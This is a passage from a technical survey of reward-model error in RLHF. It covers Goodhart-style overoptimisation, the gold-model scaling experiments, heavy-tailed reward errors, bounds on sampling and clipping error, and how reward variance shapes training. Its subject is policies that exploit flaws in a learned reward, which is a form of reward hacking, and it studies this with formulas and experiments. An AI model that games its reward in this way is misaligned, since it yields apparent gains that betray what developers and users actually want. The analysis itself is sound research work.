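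Liu and colleagues tested the modified loss on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. GPT-4 compared the outputs on 150 prompts for each model and preferred the new method to DPO 56.0% and 54.0% of the time. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, the new method scored 7.38 against 7.28 for DPO with one model and 7.92 against 7.69 with the other. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures wins against a GPT-4 model, its length-adjusted win rates were 23.3% against 21.2% for DPO and 15.5% against 15.4%. The new method did better in every comparison, but most of the gains were small.

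They also report that the probability of the preferred responses fell during DPO training but stayed notably higher with the new loss, which they interpret as less overoptimisation. However, the added term directly trains the policy to make those responses more likely, so their probability would stay higher even if the policy's errors on uncovered responses had not changed. A stronger test would track the policy's score under a separate gold reward model as the policy moved away from the preference data.

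## How optimisation selects for reward error

Even if a reward model's errors average to zero on a random sample, optimisation favours the responses that the model overrates. The resulting loss of true reward depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they are related to the true reward.

### Independent errors

Write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r=r^*+e$. The simplest way to optimise it is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose that $r^*$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed across these responses. The expected true reward of a response is then a straight-line function of its score, with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,\hat r)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$. Independence makes the covariance equal to $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, so

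$$\text{expected true gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\times\text{gain in learned reward}.$$

When true reward and error have equal variances, on average half of any gain in learned reward is error. For example, if both standard deviations are 1, the response with the highest learned reward out of 10 scores an average of 2.18 above the mean, of which 1.09 is true reward. Choosing by true reward would have gained 1.54.

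The fraction in the formula is always positive, so under these assumptions true reward never falls as the learned reward rises. If true reward rises and then falls, at least one assumption must be false. Simple correlation between the error and the true reward can't explain this pattern if the two are jointly normal, because the relation between learned and true reward is then still a straight line, which can't change direction.

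Even a large reward error is harmless if it is constant, so an error's size alone does not determine its effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect reward can produce steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, or a fall and then a rise.

### The gold-model experiments

Plotting true reward against optimisation takes far more judgements than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against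 the proxies while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, or about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at $d=4$, or about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning (RL) can't hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

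These curves average over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

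Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the RL runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, and only $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The small proxies needed new comparisons, and extra training on the old ones barely helped. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons took as many training steps as those four passes and reached 0.655.

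Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. RL used much more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, their curves were more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold score.

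Gao and colleagues think $\alpha$ is lower than the slope of the proxy score mainly because of independent error of the kind in the formula above. They attribute $\beta$ mainly to failures outside the training data, such as a proxy that learned "longer is better" from short answers. In that case, collecting fresh labels during training should reduce only the $\beta$ error. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and retrains the proxy at each, the RL formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, while the $\alpha$ term stays the same. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that the coefficients stay constant across stages, and did not test it. The split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is also an interpretation, because they measured only the total error.

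### What newer experiments change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly.

Their theory gives responses independent normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average. A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

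$$\text{true gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If the peak grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, returns to data diminish very quickly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

In the experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. The peak score clearly grows slowly with $M$, but the exact form is less certain because $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation. $\log M$ fitted this proxy slightly better when the labels were randomly noisy, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were clean.

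Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$ because, they argue, a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theorem doesn't establish that risk. The proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so optimising it harder can lead to a plateau in true reward but can't reduce it on average. An average fall in true reward has to come from how trained reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

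The newer study uses current models and varied prompts, but it selects or reweights sampled responses instead of training a policy with RL. Both studies also treat the gold model as the truth, so they leave out the gap between what annotators choose and what the designers want. Actual losses could therefore be larger.

### Heavy tails and dependence

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely against such errors. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.)

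Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ under the reference policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises the average learned reward by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of 0.013. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses raises it as much, at a divergence of 0.00003. If the chance were $e^{-x}$, the first change would require a divergence of 0.99. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and the true reward hardly changes if it is light-tailed.

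The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow. Best-of-$n$ is less exposed to this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the learned reward under best-of-$n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound rules out huge learned rewards at tiny divergences, but the true reward could still stagnate.

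Light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should be harmless. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy reweights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta} = e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}$. Because the error is independent, its factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add to 1. The policy then earns the same true reward as if it had been trained on $r^*$ with the same penalty, though it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed error, $e^{e/\beta}$ has an infinite average and the cancellation fails.

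They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could use to raise its average score much. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. These results are evidence about the tail of the score, not the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

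If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and true reward still falls, the errors are probably not independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues draw this conclusion about Gao and colleagues' results. They suggest, but did not test, that optimising a policy towards high error activates features that also lower true reward. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models, or that a better search might find heavy tails.

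Their own example shows how subtle the dependence can be. The true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Now keep only the responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises to 1, their average true reward climbs to about 0.74, but by a threshold of 4 it has dropped to about 0.32. Nearly all the responses that pass the higher threshold are mediocre ones with large positive errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least error to pass. Their point stands, since independent light-tailed error would give no limit.)

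*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a similar case in which every answer is either correct or wrong. Scores of correct answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls. The highest score among wrong answers catches up at roughly

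$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a gap of 1 between the means and $\sigma_c=1$, $n^\star$ is about 3,000 if $\sigma_w=1.25$, but only 7 if $\sigma_w=1.5$. A reward model that is usually right but gives very high scores to a few wrong answers can therefore fail after little optimisation.

### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true value can rise and then fall, without assuming any distribution for the errors. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which value increases fastest. If the true and learned directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the learned direction at first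 raises both values. When the policy reaches a face, it can continue only along that face, which may lower the true value.

For a single prompt with three possible responses, the solid is a triangle. The table shows a policy that starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest.

| | True reward | Learned reward | Probability at start | At the edge | At the end |
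|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Response B | 1 | 0.8 | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| Response C | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| Average learned reward | | | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Both rewards rank A last, so moving probability away from A raises both. Once A has no probability left, the policy can improve its score only by shifting probability from B to C. The reward model wrongly ranks C above B, so an error that did little harm at first now leads the policy to the worse of the two.

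Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. If the developer knows that the two directions differ by at most an angle $\theta$, training should stop when the learned reward gained per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible value. In the example the angle is 41 degrees, so the threshold is 65% of the maximum. The rate falls to 19% at the edge, so training stops there, with the policy at its best point.

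They tested the account on small simulated problems such as grid worlds, using blends of two random reward functions as proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the problems and proxies they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens with reward models learned from people. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, since it requires a bound on $\theta$ and a measure of distance between policies that takes a lot of computation to estimate.

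### Accuracy as a predictor of policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. If independent normal error were the only problem, accuracy would reveal everything they need. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relation and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied misled judges.) If $s$ is the share of the learned gain that is real, then

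$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $s=0.5$, the case of equal variances. An accuracy of 65% gives $s=0.21$ and one of 90% gives $s=0.90$.

To test how well accuracy works in practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, making 90 pairs. They optimised policies with best-of-$n$ and with PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model. They call this fraction regret, although higher is better.

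| Correlation between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (straight-line relation) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (agreement in rank) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The squared Pearson correlations imply that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation under best-of-$n$ and 41% under PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy could also behave very differently. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under any proxy, while with another it fell under nearly all of them, a difference that independent normal error can't explain.

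The correlations depended on the choice of test comparisons. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test set paired highly ranked responses with mid-ranked ones, perhaps because PPO moves the policy further towards high scores. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accuracy on other models' responses may be misleading. Yet when Wen and colleagues built test sets from responses by the model they were optimising, the correlation rose only slightly for PPO and fell for best-of-$n$.

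These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect. The ten models came from the same base model and differed because of random label flips, which produced a wide range of accuracies but few of the systematic errors that real labels contain. Shang and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.4 among 13 reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models matched to the policy they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy.

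How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that generate reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy performance, partly because the models' accuracies clustered between 73% and 76%. A score that also checked whether the stated reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95.

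## Errors added while the policy is trained

Policy training adds its own errors, so two policies trained against the same reward model can differ. A developer estimates the objective from a limited number of prompts and responses, often modifies the KL penalty to keep training stable, and stops after a limited number of steps.

### From the measured objective to the true one

The KL penalty is an average of log ratios, $\ell(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, over the policy's own responses. A few responses with extreme log ratios can make this average very noisy, so developers often clip each log ratio to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses, or rollouts, for each prompt, the developer measures

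$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\hat r(x_i,y_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\ell(x_i,y_{ij}),-\tau,\tau\big)\Big].$$

Tang and colleagues compare this with $J_{r^*}(\pi)$, the average true reward minus the exact penalty. Two other quantities lie between them. $J_{\hat r,\tau}$ is the value that $\hat J$ would approach with unlimited prompts and rollouts, and $J_{\hat r}$ is the same value without clipping. Adding and subtracting both gives

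$$\hat J-J_{r^*}=\underbrace{\big[\hat J-J_{\hat r,\tau}\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\big[J_{\hat r,\tau}-J_{\hat r}\big]}_{\text{clipping error}}+\underbrace{\big[J_{\hat r}-J_{r^*}\big]}_{\text{reward-shift error}}.$$

Tang and colleagues bound the size of each bracketed term separately. The coverage bound already limits the last term, so the new results concern the first two.

For rewards between 0 and 1, each rollout contributes between $-\beta\tau$ and $1+\beta\tau$ to the average, a range of width $1+2\beta\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values in a known range can stray from its expectation. Tang and colleagues apply it once to the prompts and once to the rollouts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

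$$|\text{sampling error}|\;\le\;(1+2\beta\tau)\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$, 1,000 prompts, $K=4$ rollouts per prompt and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $3\times1.5\times0.047\approx0.21$. Unlimited rollouts would remove only the $1/\sqrt K$ term and leave a bound of about 0.14, because they give no information about prompts outside the sample.

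A bound of 0.21 is about a fifth of the reward range, but the typical error is much smaller. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts and 0.3 between rollouts for the same prompt, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.015. Hoeffding's bound is larger because it uses only the range of the contributions, so it must hold even when they all sit at the two extremes.

The bound also assumes that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the prompts. If the developer uses the same prompts to pick the best of 20 saved versions of the policy, the bound rises to 0.29. Training on the prompts searches over far more policies, so for that case Tang and colleagues add a term for the KL divergence between the distribution of the policy's parameters after training and a distribution fixed in advance. If each parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model added only 0.001 to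 that divergence, the bound would exceed 200. The bound is therefore more useful for evaluating a finished policy on fresh prompts than for explaining why training generalises.

### Choosing a clipping threshold

A lower threshold narrows the range of the contributions and so reduces sampling error, but it distorts the penalty more. The clipping error is at most

$$\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big],$$

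where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the average is over the policy's responses. If every response had a log ratio of 20, a threshold of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would give an error of 1, as large as the reward range. More data wouldn't reduce it. The error usually makes the measured objective too high, because a policy's own responses tend to have positive log ratios, which clipping understates.

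Let $\alpha$ be the sampling bound divided by $1+2\beta\tau$. Raising $\tau$ slightly increases that bound at the rate $2\beta\alpha$ and reduces the clipping error at the rate $\beta\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)$. The total is smallest when

$$\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)=2\alpha.$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.07, so the developer should clip the most extreme 14% of log ratios. With 100,000 prompts, the share falls to 1.4%. The rule probably clips too much, since it relies on a bound that overstates the sampling error. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the developer sets the threshold $\tau$ from the same sample, because their theorems assume $\tau$ is fixed.

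A more serious limitation is that the rule accounts only for how accurately the developer measures the objective, but clipping also changes which policy scores best. Clipping caps the penalty for any response at $\beta\tau$, or 0.5 for $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$. Suppose the reference policy gives one response once in 10 billion times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 while scoring ordinary responses 0.4. Without clipping, a policy that always gives this response would receive a penalty of 2.3, more than any reward in the range could offset. With clipping, the penalty is only 0.5, so the policy's net score of 0.5 beats the reference policy's 0.4. Clipping can therefore undo the protection against rare, overrated responses that the penalty was meant to provide.

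### Dividing the budget

If every rollout costs the same and prompts are free, the sampling bound is lowest with one rollout per prompt and as many prompts as possible. In practice, a language model has to process each new prompt before it can respond, and it can reuse that work for further rollouts. If processing a prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, the best number of rollouts is

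$$K=\max\big\{1,\,(c_p/c_r)^{2/3}\big\}.$$

If a prompt costs eight times as much as a response, the result is four rollouts per prompt. If responses cost more than prompts, it is still one. Tang and colleagues also derive a version that uses variances instead of ranges, in which $K$ is roughly $\sqrt{c_p/c_r}$ times the ratio of the standard deviation between rollouts to that between prompts. With the standard deviations above and equal costs, $K$ is 1.5.

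This advice applies to measuring the value of a given policy. One rollout per prompt would not work for training methods such as GRPO, which estimate the gradient by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

Tang and colleagues give no formula for how many preference labels to buy. They note only that labels can reduce the reward model's error, and that labels covering responses like the policy's can also reduce the coverage coefficient. A developer can still compare the sizes of the terms. In the earlier example with a coverage coefficient of 10, the bound was 1 for the reward-shift error and 0.21 for the sampling error, so spending more on prompts to shrink the sampling bound would be a poor use of money.

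### A split that includes optimisation

Tang and colleagues' split applies to any policy, good or bad. It concerns the gap between a policy's measured and true value, so it doesn't reveal whether training found the best policy available. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, address that question in work that appeared at about the same time. Let $J$ be the objective over all prompts and $J_S$ the same objective averaged over the $n$ sampled prompts. If $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, $\pi_S^*$ maximises $J_S$, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training returns, then

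$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{|J(\pi^*)-J_S(\pi_S^*)|}_{\text{concentration}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\pi_S^*)-J_S(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

This split resembles Bottou and Bousquet's but has no approximation error, because Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the policy class contains the best policy. They also assume that the true reward of every response is available during training.

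Those assumptions make the problem much easier. Because the same weights are optimal on every prompt, a small sample of prompts may leave some weights undetermined, but it doesn't pull the solution towards the wrong weights. Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently large sample identifies the true weights exactly if the features vary enough. If they don't, the paper assumes that the part of any response's features that the sampled prompts fail to cover shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The regret of the best policy for the sample then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

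Stopping after $T$ steps adds an error term of order $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent on all the prompts at once, and $T^{-1/8}$ for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps, and halving the second takes 256 times as many. With 1,000 prompts, stochastic gradient ascent would need on the order of $n^4$ steps, or a trillion, to match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Both terms are upper bounds, so real training may converge much faster. Li and colleagues' simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agree with the predicted dependence on $n$ and show the gap falling as $T$ grows.

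The two papers' terms correspond as follows.

| Source of error | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | Part of sampling error | Concentration and generalisation errors |
| Too few rollouts | Part of sampling error | None, since they average over responses exactly |
| Clipped penalty | Clipping error | None, since they use the exact penalty |
| Wrong reward | Reward-shift error | None, since they use the true reward |
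| Training that stops short | None | Optimisation error |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. Their theorems support a narrower claim, because they assume a limited number of prompts but perfect feedback on each one.

A bound on regret under a learned reward needs terms from both papers. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the penalised true reward. Then

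$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)=\big[J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Tang and colleagues' three errors, together with the extra allowance for a policy trained on the same prompts, account for the first and last bracketed terms. The middle bracketed term is at most the optimisation error.

### When the reward model barely separates likely responses

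Optimisation error depends on the reward model as well as on the number of steps. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for response $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average learned reward on that prompt. A response therefore has a large effect only if it is both common and far from average. In the table below, two reward models rank four responses correctly and use the same range of scores, but their gradients differ greatly.

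| Response | Probability | Score from model 1 | Gradient | Score from model 2 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | −0.0005 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| Fair | 49.9% | 0.50 | −0.0025 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Good | 49.9% | 0.51 | +0.0025 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 1 | +0.0005 | 1 | +0.0005 |

Model 2 moves the policy from fair to good responses about 80 times faster at the start. Neither model makes the excellent response much more likely, because the policy so rarely gives it.

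This difference shows up in the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses, which is about 0.0005 for model 1 and 0.16 for model 2. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $(\text{variance})^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The proof shows that both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The result covers language models that generate one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

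Multiplying every score by 10 would enlarge the gradient, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking, so both models in the table would choose the same response.

The paper tests the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several rewards. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. All the rewards were on a common scale.

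| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
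| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned models raised it more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

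The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the reward that the researchers built to be accurate but slow, and they acknowledge that it varies with the choice of reward models. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary models in exactly the same order, so comparing those models can't show which of the two matters. The experiment establishes that ranking responses perfectly is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that low variance is a common problem among reward models trained in the usual way.

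High variance alone doesn't ensure that a reward model improves the true reward either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models. One 2-billion-parameter reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking can identify the best one for every policy. Fast early progress can be misleading too, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

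### Errors that training never reaches

The same dependence on probability can make some reward errors harmless. In the worst cases of Fluri and colleagues, a reward model overrates a very rare response. These cases assume that training finds the optimal policy for the learned reward, but gradient training may stop long before it reaches that policy.

Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for a single prompt and a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features. They compare training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong by at most $\Delta$ on some set of responses. Up to time $T$, the two policies assign probabilities to any set of responses that differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that the starting policy gives the misjudged responses a total probability below

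$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta=B=1$, the limit is about one in a million at $T=1$ and four in 100 billion at $T=2$. One unit of time is short. If a policy with two independent features chose equally between responses with rewards of 1 and −1, it would reach only about 72/28 in that time. The guarantee therefore covers early training and weakens quickly, though actual training may stay safe for longer.

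### Prompts and responses outside the preference data

A reward model can score any response to any prompt, so a developer can train the policy on far more data than annotators have labelled. In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023; a different group from the Li and colleagues above) examine how much this helps by comparing DPO, which uses only the labelled responses, with two methods that use a reward model. One trains on new responses to the labelled prompts, and the other on responses to additional, unlabelled prompts.

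When a policy is trained with a reward model on the labelled prompts, its regret is at most $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward and $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from using a finite set of prompts. If training uses no new responses, the bound increases by $2\varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from using a finite set of responses. More prompts should reduce $\varepsilon_s$.

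Taken literally, the bound is too loose to compare the methods. $\varepsilon_s$ is defined as the worst case over every reward function with values between 0 and 1. One such function gives 0 to every prompt in the sample and 1 to all others. If prompts vary continuously, as they do in the experiments, $\varepsilon_s$ is then 1 and the bound is at least 2, although regret can't exceed 1. The analysis correctly lists sources of error, but evidence of how much each one matters has to come from the experiments.

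The first experiment used a simple problem with four actions and 20 labelled comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on its training data ranged from 60% to 80% across ten runs. Training with the reward model gave lower regret than DPO even when the policy and reward model used the same features. When they used different features, adding 200 unlabelled prompts reduced regret further. DPO came close to the best policy near the labelled prompts but did worse elsewhere.

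In the second experiment, neural networks learned from 50 comparisons, with 50-dimensional prompts and ten actions. Both methods with a reward model clearly beat DPO. Using twice as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones improved the results, but adding more helped little. The main limit by then may have been error in the learned reward, which extra prompts can't correct.

These conditions favour the reward model, because its class could represent the true reward closely and the new prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If a developer instead adds medical prompts to policy training when the reward model was trained mostly on casual conversation, the sampling error falls but the reward-shift error may grow. The paper compares DPO to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to an expert's recorded actions and likewise has no training signal in situations outside the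 data.

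## Errors of policies learned from demonstrations and logged data

Behavioural cloning needs no reward model, but it is prone to compounding error in tasks with many steps. Each action affects what the policy faces next, so one small mistake can lead to a situation that the expert's demonstrations never covered, where the policy is more likely to make another. This problem affects robots and self-driving cars. It can also affect language models that imitate human text, where each token is an action and the state is everything written so far.

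### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. Let $Q^\pi_h(x,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the policy is in state $x$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. Write $Q^\pi_h(x,\pi')$ for its average when $\pi'$ chooses that one action. The performance difference lemma relates the expert $\pi^*$ to the learned policy $\hat\pi$:

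$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{x_h\sim\pi^*}\big[Q^{\hat\pi}_h(x_h,\pi^*)-Q^{\hat\pi}_h(x_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

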